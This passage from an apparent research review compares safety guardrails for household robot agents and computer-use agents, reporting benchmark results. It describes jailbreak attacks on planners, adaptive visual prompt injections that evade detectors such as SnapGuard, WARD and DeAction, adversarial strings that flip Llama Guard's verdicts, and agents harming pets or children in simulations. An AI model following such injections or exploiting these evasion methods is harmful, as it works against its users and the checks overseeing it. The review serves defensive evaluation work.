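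Chang and colleagues then sorted the harmful episodes by the short explanations the agents wrote after acting. In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim or the danger. In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but didn't recognise what its action would do. In 16.3%, it recognised a danger and went ahead anyway, often while trying to work around it. Only 8.7% involved a mistake about what was in the scene, such as saying that a lit stove was off.

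An agent that never mentions a cat may not have registered it, so the true share of perception errors could be higher. But most of the models called the same scenes risky when asked, which suggests that they could see the hazard but didn't consider it while acting. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The reminder added no visual information, so the improvement came from how the agents used the information they already had.

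Much of this harm would therefore still happen with better cameras, and the right decision-side control depends on the case. In the microwave scene, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit it with the door. A motion filter could prevent that if it covered the moving door as well as the arm. In other scenes, agents put medicine within a baby's reach without touching the baby. Preventing that would require a rule about medicine and children.

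## Which works better when both are tried on the same household agent?

In the most direct comparison so far, a simple filter on the user's request gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. It cut the share of attacks that ended in harm from 47.7% to 20.1% and blocked only 2.7% of safe requests. A guardrail that checked every action cut that share to 5.8% but blocked 91% of safe requests.

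Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on a simulated household agent that plans in language, but it covers only part of the choice between perception-side and decision-side controls. The guardrails that act before planning can block a request, but none of them hides an object or weakens a concept. The most successful one reads only the words of the request and ignores the camera image. The results therefore show when to inspect what an agent is doing, but not whether editing what it sees would work better.

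### Six guardrails on one agent

The planner, GPT-4o, worked in more than 80 simulated floor plans. Wang and colleagues gave it 300 safe and 300 unsafe tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of household instructions. The unsafe tasks cover ten kinds of danger, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. The researchers altered these tasks with five attacks: POEX, RoboPair and three versions of BadRobot (contextual jailbreak, safety misalignment and conceptual deception).

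They placed guardrails at three stages. A perception-stage guardrail acts before planning, a planning-stage guardrail checks the finished plan, and a control-stage guardrail checks each action just before the agent carries it out. RoboGuard worked on plans, while AgentSpec and RoboSafe worked on actions. The other three guardrails were:

- **Llama Guard 3 Vision**, which Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, built to moderate chatbots. It sorts unsafe content into 13 categories, such as violent crime, defamation and false election information. None of them is specifically about household accidents.
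- **EMBGuard**, a small vision-language model that judges whether a proposed action is dangerous in a particular scene.
- **MADRA**, in which several language models debate whether an instruction is safe. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, designed it for household agents.

The table shows results for the text-only version of each guardrail. Bypass and hazard success rates are averages over the five attacks, and running time is relative to the unguarded agent. Starred figures come from a repeat of the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, in which the unguarded agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks.

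| Guardrail | Stage | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | False-positive rate | Safe tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard | Perception | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | 59.2%* | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | Perception | 33.1% | 19.7% | 18.1%* | – | 0.96 |
| MADRA | Perception | 22.1% | 13.4% | 5.7%* | – | 2.67 |
| Llama Guard | Planning | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | About 1 |
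| EMBGuard | Planning | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | About 1 |
| RoboGuard | Planning | 82.1% | 23.9% | 3.3%* | – | 2.77 |
| AgentSpec | Control | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | Control | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

Every guardrail reduced harm. AgentSpec reduced it least, by about a quarter, but hardly affected the agent's success on safe tasks.

Both planners are older than the leading models that Chang and colleagues tested in their hazardous scenes, so a newer planner might refuse more of these attacks on its own. The agent called ready-made skills in a simulator, so the results don't cover clumsy movements, poor camera images or VLAs that write no plan.

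### RoboSafe blocked almost everything

RoboSafe intervened in 92.8% of the attacks and 91.0% of the safe requests, so it barely distinguished between them. Blocking 91% of all requests at random would have cut harm to about 4.3%, lower than RoboSafe's 5.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute RoboSafe's strong defence to its checks immediately before each action, but in this test nearly all of that protection could have come from stopping the agent most of the time.

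The guardrail's developers got a very different result on safe tasks from the same benchmark. In *RoboSafe*, agents completed an average of 89% of these tasks with the guardrail and about 96% without it. Under 5% of unsafe tasks succeeded with the guardrail, so the two studies agree that it blocks most unsafe tasks but disagree about how much it interferes with safe ones.

The difference may come from how each team set up the guardrail. The developers had Gemini-2.5-flash list the objects in the camera image, while Wang and colleagues used a text-only version. The developers also found that the choice of model affected the results. The 91% therefore comes from one setup and may not apply to the method in general.

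AgentSpec performed more consistently. In the RoboSafe paper's tests, it reduced the share of unsafe tasks that agents completed from 84% to 66%, and they still completed 91% of safe tasks.

### Debating and replanning

MADRA came second to RoboSafe in preventing harm with GPT-4o as the planner. Each model in the debate judges whether the instruction is safe and gives a reason. A separate critic model then marks each argument from 0 to 100 on four qualities and combines the marks:

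score = 0.3 × logic + 0.3 × risks identified + 0.3 × evidence + 0.1 × clarity

Suppose a debater objects to boiling water because the kettle's wire might be broken, although the instruction doesn't mention a broken wire. With invented marks of 70, 80, 10 and 90, the argument scores 57, with most of the lost points due to poor evidence. The debaters revise their answers after receiving the scores and each other's arguments. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides.

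In their own tests on SafeAgentBench, Wang, Zhao and Zhang found that different teams of models rejected 83–97% of unsafe tasks and 5–30% of safe ones. None of the unsafe tasks contained jailbreak attacks. A debate among the models took 10–15 seconds, which is acceptable before a chore begins but too slow for checking every movement.

MADRA did much worse in the repeat with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its bypass rate rose from 22.1% to 47.9%, and its hazard success rate from 13.4% to 24.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the attacks, RoboPair and contextual jailbreak, adapt to each planner. But they describe contextual jailbreak as using a fixed template. Llama Guard's bypass rate against that attack hardly changed, while MADRA's rose from 29.7% to 61.3%, so something in MADRA's set-up probably changed too, perhaps the models in its debate.

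RoboGuard's results are also hard to interpret, because it halved the harm despite a bypass rate of 82.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning, but replanning can't explain what happened in the bypassed episodes, because RoboGuard never intervened in them. Even if RoboGuard had prevented harm in every episode it interrupted, the hazard success rate should have fallen only to about 30%, not 23.9%. The researchers may have counted some replanned episodes as bypassed. The hazard success rate is a better guide here than the bypass rate, because it measures what happened in the simulated room.

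### The same guardrail before and after planning

Comparing RoboSafe with Llama Guard can't isolate the effect of stage, because their models and rules also differ. The fairest test uses the same guardrail at two stages, as Wang and colleagues did with both Llama Guard and EMBGuard.

On average, it made almost no difference to harm whether the guard checked the request or the plan. With Llama Guard, 20.1% of attacks succeeded when it checked the request and 21.2% when it checked the plan. With EMBGuard, the figures were 19.7% and 19.6%.

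False positives increased at the planning stage. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe requests before planning and 21.7% afterwards. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, EMBGuard's false-positive rate rose from 18.1% to 26.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. A plan to make a salad, for example, includes picking up a knife and slicing.

The opposite happened when Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard on chatbots. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of safe prompts but only 1.6% of safe responses, and it caught a larger share of harmful responses than of harmful prompts. Llama Guard was trained on chatbot responses, which look nothing like a list of robot commands, so training it on plans might remove some of the false positives.

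Checking only the request also has a weakness that the averages obscure: it works much less well against some kinds of attack than others. At the perception stage, Llama Guard missed 15% of RoboPair attacks but 67% of conceptual deception attacks. At the planning stage, it missed between 41% and 48% of each kind. The planning results may have varied less because a plan has to list the agent's actions however the user words the request.

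An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the table shows both the average hazard success rate and the rate for the most successful of the five attacks.

| Guardrail | Stage | Average | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Perception | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard | Planning | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| EMBGuard | Perception | 19.7% | 35.4% |
| EMBGuard | Planning | 19.6% | 22.8% |

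Checking the plan works better against an attacker who has tried all five. Whether that justifies the extra false positives depends on how often people attack the robot.

An earlier check can also stop the agent sooner. When Llama Guard blocked an attack at the perception stage, the episode ended after 2–6% of the time the unguarded agent took. When it blocked an attack at the planning stage, the episode ended after 30–88% of that time, because the guardrail had to wait for the plan. A control-stage guardrail may intervene after the agent has carried out several steps. For example, it may stop the agent from turning on a microwave after the agent has already put a metal fork inside.

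The guardrails also differ in how long they take to run. On safe tasks, AgentSpec's fixed rules added almost no delay, and each version of Llama Guard and EMBGuard took at most 0.6 seconds per episode. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. The running times in the first table make guardrails that block often look faster than they are, because a blocked episode ends early. Even so, RoboSafe made the whole system more than four times slower.

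### What the camera image adds

Giving the guardrails the camera image as well as the text made them miss more attacks. It also reduced false positives.

| Guardrail and stage | Hazard success, text | Hazard success, text and image | False positives, text | False positives, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, perception | 20.1% | 28.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard, planning | 21.2% | 34.1% | 21.7% | 11.7% |
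| EMBGuard, planning | 19.6% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 19.4% |

EMBGuard's hazard success rate at the perception stage also rose, from 19.7% to 32.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects fill most of the image and make the guardrail more likely to classify the request as safe. The judges in HazardArena showed a similar pattern.

Adding the image seems to have made the guardrails both more lenient and worse at telling attacks from safe requests. With text alone, Llama Guard at the planning stage blocked 56% of attacks and 22% of safe requests, a gap of 34 points. With the image, it blocked 34% of attacks and 12% of safe requests, a gap of 22 points.

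This test favours text, because many SafeAgentBench instructions state the danger outright, such as putting a fork in the microwave and turning it on. Text is not enough when only the scene reveals the danger, as with the can of gasoline that the instruction doesn't name.

In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied hazards of this second kind. For example, an instruction to heat food in the microwave is safe if the bowl is ceramic but dangerous if it is metal. Their guardrail, also called HomeGuard, first draws boxes around the objects the robot will handle and any nearby objects that could make the task dangerous, then judges the risk from those parts of the image.

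HomeGuard was tested on 512 unsafe and 272 safe images. The first two rows of the table show the model that was trained to make the small version of HomeGuard.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, given the correct boxes | 84.7% | 22.8% |
| HomeGuard-4B | 90.0% | 22.0% |
| HomeGuard-4B, trained without rewards for accurate boxes | 91.0% | 42.4% |

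Pointing the model to the relevant objects improved both measures, even without further training. Training without this guidance produced a model that caught the hazards but raised nearly twice as many false alarms (last row). An image can therefore help a guardrail that first locates the relevant details.

HomeGuard was tested separately from the six guardrails in the main comparison. On SafeAgentBench, its larger version flagged 80.8% of unsafe tasks but also 30.7% of safe ones. Lu and colleagues tested the guardrail on still images, not on a physical robot.

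### Conspicuous objects and actual danger

Many false positives may occur because models react to a dangerous-looking object without considering the action. *EMBGuard* tests this by keeping the hazard the same and changing the robot's action. For example, if a plant stands above a power strip, watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip away is safe.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrongly flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases. General-purpose models also predicted conspicuous hazards (fire, electrical, slipping and cutting) too often, and missed more of the cases involving crushing, contamination or toxic chemicals. EMBGuard's predictions were more balanced because its training data paired the same hazards with both safe and dangerous actions.

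EMBGuard's overall accuracy was still poor. The larger version correctly classified 54.3% of 329 cases based on real photographs. Since 179 of those cases were risky, a program that always answered "risky" would have scored 54.4%. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the highest-scoring model, at 58.4%, while people scored 85.6% on a smaller sample. EMBGuard did better on computer-generated images, scoring 71.2%, compared with 63.8% for always answering "risky".

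The reason a guardrail gives also matters if the agent will replan. Planners chose a suitable remedy in 90.4% of cases when the guardrail correctly identified both the kind of risk and its source, compared with 28.4% when it got both wrong. For instance, an agent told that a kettle on a wet sink is a slipping hazard may dry the floor and leave the electrical danger in place.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 requests

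Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by averaging five measures with equal weight. Llama Guard, applied to text at the perception stage, ranks first and RoboSafe ranks last, whichever planner the agent uses. But the equal weights don't reflect how rarely a harmful request would come up in most households.

Suppose a robot receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks like those in the test and 990 are safe. The table applies the rates measured with GPT-4o and adds the option of switching the robot off.

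| Control | Safe requests blocked | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8 |
| AgentSpec | 33 | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard, text, perception | 27 | 2.0 |
| RoboSafe | 901 | 0.6 |
| Robot switched off | 990 | 0 |

Llama Guard blocks about 10 safe requests for each harm it prevents. RoboSafe would prevent another 1.4 harms but block 874 more safe requests, or about 610 per additional harm prevented. Switching the robot off instead of using RoboSafe would prevent the remaining 0.6 harms and block only 155 more safe requests per harm. An owner who would accept 610 blocked requests per harm prevented, perhaps to avoid a fatal fire, should also accept 155, so on these figures RoboSafe is never the best choice.

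The conclusion would change if RoboSafe performed as it did in its developers' tests, where it lowered success on safe tasks by about 7 percentage points. At that rate, roughly 71 of 990 safe requests would fail. If RoboSafe still allowed only 0.6 harms, about 31 more safe requests would fail than with Llama Guard for each additional harm prevented, a tradeoff many owners would accept.

The share of requests that are harmful matters too. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, Llama Guard would block about 97 safe requests for each harm it prevented. This calculation treats every harm as equally serious, although the benchmark's dangers range from damaged property to poisoning.

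### Attackers who target the guardrail

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacks targeted the planner and did not adapt to the guardrail. Llama Guard's weights are public, so an attacker can search for inputs that it misclassifies.

Chi and colleagues tested attacks on Llama Guard in chatbot conversations. When it checked prompts, adding an optimised string of text to harmful ones raised the share it classified as safe from 4% to 72%. In a separate set of prompts, small changes to the pixels of an accompanying image raised the share from 21% to 70%. Changing the prompt was much less effective when Llama Guard checked the chatbot's response instead. The share of harmful responses classified as safe rose from 16% to 30% with the added text, and from 6% to 22% with the image changes.

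An attacker can influence an agent's plan but doesn't write it, as with a chatbot's response. A planning-stage guardrail may therefore hold up better against an adaptive attacker than a filter on the request, though Wang and colleagues did not test this on the household agent.

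## Which controls protect agents that operate a computer screen?

In a demanding test from November 2026, no add-on control reliably protected a small agent from hostile web pages. Once attackers adapted their pages to the control, 70% to 99% of attacks succeeded, whether the control inspected the page, checked each click or warned the agent. Retraining one detector on the attack pages stopped all the original attacks, but the retrained detector also flagged 39% to 77% of the benchmark's harmless pop-ups.

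Two approaches outside that test look more promising. Some leading commercial models resisted nearly all such attacks in their makers' own tests. A research system that hides anything outsiders could have written blocked every attack in its tests, though it completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

### Outsiders can write on the screen

In the household comparison, attackers could choose the wording of the instruction but could not rearrange the room. On a screen, strangers write much of what the agent sees, and visual prompt injection exploits this. Anyone can post a comment, send an email or buy an advertisement, and the agent may receive it in the same screenshot as the user's own files.

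A computer-use agent's actions are also harder to judge than a robot's. Most people would recognise the danger of a gasoline can on a lit stove, but they can't judge a click at pixel (512, 742) without knowing what is under the pointer. Even a button's label may not show where the button leads. The destination address is in the page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into the visible page.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that a screenshot mixes trusted and untrusted material with no boundary between them. Software can also consult the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on screen that exists mainly for screen readers, but the tree can leave out visible parts of the page.

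A browser agent receives a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields along with the screenshot, and it picks from that list instead of clicking on coordinates as a screenshot-only agent does.

### Inspecting the page

SnapGuard and WARD are perception-side controls that look for an injection before the agent acts on the page. SnapGuard reads only the screenshot. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, noticed that injected content often makes a page unusually smooth, so their software measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, g, and calculates the variance:

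φ = E[g²] − (E[g])²

E is the average over the page. If φ falls below 4,450, the page is suspicious. In the examples, two harmless pages scored about 17,000 and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

SnapGuard also extracts text from the screenshot twice, once from the original and once after inverting the near-white areas to make faint lettering visible. It then searches the text for prompts to click, requests for passwords, advertisements for links and commands to override the agent's instructions.

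SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight kinds, but the rate for individual kinds ranged from 13% to 82%. It wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. Its main advantage is that it takes only 1.81 seconds per image and needs no large model. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, took 14.5 seconds and caught 55% of attacks, with no false alarms.

WARD, from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, is a small vision-language model that reads the user's task and the HTML as well as the screenshot. It reports whether the page contains an injection, where it is and what it is trying to achieve. Because it runs alongside the agent and finishes first, it adds no delay. Its training had three stages:

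1. The model learned from about 178,000 labelled examples, roughly half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones contained an ordinary pop-up, notice or message.
2. It then trained on 21,000 more examples, half of which included text meant to talk the guard itself out of raising an alarm.
3. Finally, an attacker model kept writing new injections, and the guard trained on those it had missed.

In one test where the page also contained text addressed to the guard, the larger version of WARD caught all of the attacks with full training but only 17% without the second training stage.

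Both versions of WARD also caught every attack in four existing collections, three of them made by other teams. During ordinary browsing, the larger one raised a false alarm on 0.25% of 7,605 steps. Even that rate could produce mostly false alarms, because injections are rare on the web as a whole. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or one for every 78,000 addresses. At that frequency, a detector with WARD's error rate would raise nearly 200 false alarms for each real injection. (An agent's actual risk could be much higher, since attackers can put injections where agents are likely to go.)

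Cao and colleagues also let an attacker try up to ten times per page, and it got past the two versions of WARD on about 3% and 6% of pages. This attacker came from the same program that had trained WARD, so a different attacker might do better.

### Checking the action

DeAction is a decision-side control. It lets the agent see any page, then checks whether the agent's next action is acceptable. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as acceptable if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly helps with the task. An inefficient click can pass if it is a genuine attempt to do what the user asked.

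DeAction first runs a quick check that approves obvious steps, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email. In live tests, 45% of actions passed this way, in about 3 seconds each. For the rest, a language model checks the screenshot for injected instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the result and compares it with the task. If the model rejects the action, it explains why, and the agent can propose an alternative up to three times.

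With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the checking model, DeAction caught 76.8% of the unacceptable actions in a set of 2,264 actions, and 89.9% of its objections were correct. But 44% of the actions in that set were unacceptable, far more than in normal use. These figures imply that DeAction wrongly objected to about 7% of the acceptable actions, so most of its objections could be wrong when nobody is attacking the agent.

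Agents can try again after a rejection, which limits the damage from these errors. In live tests with the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, agents eventually replaced 78% of the rejected actions with acceptable ones. The table shows how three agents performed on tasks with injections and on ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with DeAction |
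|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% → 6.0% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's 2025 agent | 42.0% → 4.0% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32.0% → 2.0% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The checks took about a quarter of each step's time. However, these attacks were not designed to get past DeAction, and Ning and colleagues report that well-disguised instructions sometimes got past it.

### Predicting consequences, or just warning the agent

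Some actions look sensible but cause trouble later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project then works, but other programs that relied on the old version break.

The SafePred guardrail uses a language model to predict a proposed action's immediate effect on the screen and its long-term effect on the task. The model compares both predictions with a list of safety rules. If the expected violations are too serious, SafePred sends the agent an explanation of the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

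On WASP, a set of web tasks with injections, an agent based on GPT-4o obeyed the safety rules in 54.8% of tasks without SafePred and 97.6% with it. Its task success rose from 63.1% to 97.6%, since an agent that ignores the injection can continue its task. The evidence on delayed harm is weaker because the agent already obeyed the rules in 93.2% of the delayed-harm tasks without SafePred, which left little room for improvement. SafePred raised this to 100%. A general safety prompt did too, but the agent finished only 2.3% of the tasks with that prompt.

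The easiest control to add is a warning in the agent's prompt, such as an instruction to ignore pop-ups or to reject anything that conflicts with the user's request. If the agent disregards the warning, nothing stops it from clicking. A longer version, called in-context defence, adds worked examples in which an agent recognises an injection and refuses to follow it.

### When the harmful part is out of sight

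Most earlier tests used injections that openly stated what the attacker wanted. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 pages where the visible request looks ordinary and the harmful destination doesn't appear in the screenshot. Half were for a browser agent and half for a screenshot-only agent. Each page was run three times, so each control faced 540 attacks on each type of agent.

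The researchers recorded how far each attack got:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches a page the attacker controls.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks or types on that page.
- **Compromise:** the agent takes the harmful step, which is to request a file, type into a fake sign-in form or grant a permission.

Engagement and compromise count only if they happen before the control intervenes. The table gives compromise rates first for pages that were the same for every control, then for pages adapted to each control in at most ten tries.

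| Control | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot-only agent, fixed | Screenshot-only agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| WARD (larger version) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning to ignore pop-ups | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| In-context defence | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

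SnapGuard did best on the fixed pages, but largely because it reacted to how they looked rather than to the instructions on them. Nearly all its alarms came from its smoothness check, which the plain borders around the browser agent's screenshots tended to trigger. Most of its protection disappeared against adaptive attacks.

Adaptive attacks weakened DeAction least on the browser agent, where they raised the compromise rate by less than 4 percentage points, but the agent was still compromised in about three quarters of runs. On the screenshot-only agent, DeAction lost most of its effect.

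Agents that received the warning were compromised slightly more often than unprotected ones. In-context defence worked better on the screenshot-only agent, but mainly against fake sign-in forms, because its examples show an agent refusing to enter a password.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how the model behind these two agents performs on the adapted pages without a control. Some of the increase may therefore come from the adapted pages being better at persuading the agent rather than at evading the control. This would explain why the adaptive rates for WARD are higher than the rates with no control.

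The three measures also help distinguish protection from luck. The unprotected browser agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, but in 15.3% of these runs it then did nothing there, for reasons unrelated to any safety control.

SnapGuard intervened late when protecting the screenshot-only agent. In the fixed test, the agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but SnapGuard always raised an alarm before the agent touched anything. It failed only when a single click requested a file, leaving no later page to inspect.

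A compromise doesn't always mean real damage, because any text typed into the fake form counted, whether or not it was a password. But a patient attacker might succeed more often than one limited to ten tries.

### Why the checks missed it

Suppose two copies of a shopping page show the same sign-in notice, but the button leads to the shop on one copy and to an attacker's server on the other. If the screenshots are identical, a detector that receives only the screenshot must classify both pages the same way, so it can stop the attack only by blocking the real sign-in as well.

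SnapGuard is in this position. WARD is designed to read HTML too, so a missing address probably doesn't fully explain its failure on the browser agent. It learned to find malicious instructions, but also to treat ordinary notices as safe, from thousands of harmless pop-ups. A polite request with a bad address behind it resembles those harmless examples more than the attacks.

Both detectors work much better when a page is openly malicious. Zhang and colleagues also tested SnapGuard, WARD and DeAction on pop-ups of this kind in VPI-Bench, an older benchmark, and each cut the browser agent's compromise rate from 35.1% to zero.

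DeAction has a further weakness because it checks whether a click helps with the user's task. A click on a sign-in button looks relevant to booking a hotel, since signing in could well be a necessary step. DeAction was better at rejecting requests with no obvious connection to the task. Adaptive attacks that needed the browser agent to grant a permission succeeded against DeAction only 43.3% of the time.

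The test did not include SafePred, but it would probably have the same problem, because a model can't predict where a click leads if neither the screen nor its other inputs contain the address. A safer design would look up the address before the click and compare it with the sites the task requires, although a trusted address can still redirect the browser elsewhere.

### What protection cost in false alarms

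Zhang and colleagues ran the controls on the home pages of ten websites, with and without an ordinary cookie banner. The detectors raised no alarms, but DeAction flagged something in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot-only agent.

This result probably understates DeAction's performance. The researchers replayed recorded runs and ended each one at the first objection, so the agent had no chance to try another action. The 43 alarms therefore don't mean 43 failed tasks. The researchers also replaced the checking model with the small Qwen3-VL-8B, and Ning and colleagues had found that DeAction performs notably worse with a weaker model in the detailed check. A stronger model might raise fewer alarms and miss fewer attacks.

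Retraining a detector on the new attacks also had drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WARD on their attack pages, then tested it on those attacks and on harmless pop-ups.

| Measure | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, browser agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| Compromise, screenshot-only agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, browser agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, screenshot-only agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |

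The detector also flagged more than 40% of the harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, where it had previously flagged none. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general more than to recognise dangerous ones. The comparison uses the fixed attack pages, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detector would withstand a new round of adaptation.

### How far stronger models protect themselves

The agent in these tests was Qwen3-VL-8B, which has only about 8 billion parameters. Pages that had compromised it also compromised two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, in more than 80% of runs under every control. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers train them to resist injections.

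Anthropic's figures have improved quickly. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and 1.4% with added safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the later Opus 5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

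Browser results may not carry over to agents that operate a whole desktop. In Anthropic's figures, reproduced by the blog Superalign, the older Opus 4.6 never followed an injection while coding in a terminal. When the model operated a graphical screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A low success rate for a single attempt is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist a persistent attacker.

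OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when attacks came directly through chat, and more often when they came through tools or outside content, which is the route that matters for an agent reading web pages.

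OpenAI also measures unintended behaviour during computer use, which includes more than injections. According to the developer site Tenten, the rate fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. An added safeguard called Auto-Review reduced Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, so it helped the weaker model far more.

Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* lists Sol's scores for asking the user to confirm an action first: 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 in general. Seip and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. A user who can't see where a button leads may also have no better basis for deciding than the agent had.

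In a small outside test, Seip and colleagues chose ten injection tasks they considered hard and ran them through Anthropic's computer-use service with its default safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. The smaller Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails and sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. In a larger set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added control, followed 38.5% of the injections that claimed to be a necessary part of the task. So commercial models can be vulnerable too, not just small open ones. Nobody has yet published results for the strongest models on Zhang and colleagues' pages.

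### Hiding whatever an outsider could have written

Seip and colleagues argue that neither training nor detectors can rule out a successful injection. Their system, SA-CUA, instead keeps untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions:

1. For each website or program, a language model writes rules about which screen elements only the operator can change. It proposes them from the page's structure with the text removed, so an injection can't influence the proposal.
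2. During the task, software masks the whole screen and uncovers only the elements that count as trusted. The planning model works from this version.
3. A second model reads the full screen and answers the planner's questions, but it can't act. The planner receives each answer sealed. It can pass the answer on to the user but can't read it.
4. If the planner needs to read or act on an answer, software must first verify it against a trusted source, such as the user's contact book.
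5. Software blocks any click or typing in a masked area.

Masking changes what the planner sees and the last step limits what it can do, so the system combines both kinds of control. The fourth step deals with attacks that replace one plausible value with another. If an email from a lookalike address asks for the sales report, the address won't match the colleague's entry in the contact book. The attacker can make the match fail but can't choose what the address is compared with.

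The table compares SA-CUA with an unprotected agent when both use the open model Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Tasks | Measure | Unprotected | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 with an injection posing as a necessary step | Attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| 78 with a false value, such as a wrong address | Attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% |
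| | Tasks completed | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| 36 ordinary desktop tasks | Tasks completed | 58.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 ordinary web tasks | Tasks completed | 90.9% | 50.5% |

An earlier system, CaMeL-CUA, also blocked every attack, but its planner never sees the screen, and it completed only 18.5% of the first set of tasks. SA-CUA keeps much more of the agent's usefulness under attack. It reduces usefulness most on ordinary tasks, many of which require the agent to act on information that no trusted source can confirm.

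Its safety depends on the masking rules never exposing text that an attacker could have written. On 160 screens that the researchers labelled by hand, the rules exposed no untrusted free text, but they also hid about 62% of the trusted elements. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, successful tasks used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes) as with the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times when the system could reuse stored computations.

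SA-CUA has not been tested on Zhang and colleagues' pages. If a pop-up came from an advertiser, the mask should cover it and the software should refuse the click, wherever the button led. This protection assumes the user has listed trustworthy sites and contacts, and that no attacker has taken control of them. It also doesn't stop the agent from accidentally revealing private information, for example in a public post.

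SA-CUA still can't handle some requests. If a user asks the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, the only evidence that a laptop meets it may be the seller's description. SA-CUA can't act on that description without trusting the seller, so the user has to check it or buy the laptop without the agent's help.

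## Do the two kinds of control add up when used together?

Two controls add up only to the extent that they miss different hazards. In one large measurement, fixed rules and an AI judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous agent actions, about the rate predicted from their separate miss rates. Two AI judges together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the rate predicted for them.

That experiment used written descriptions of actions. No published test appears to have combined a perception-side control with a decision-side control on a robot and compared using both with using each alone.

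### The arithmetic

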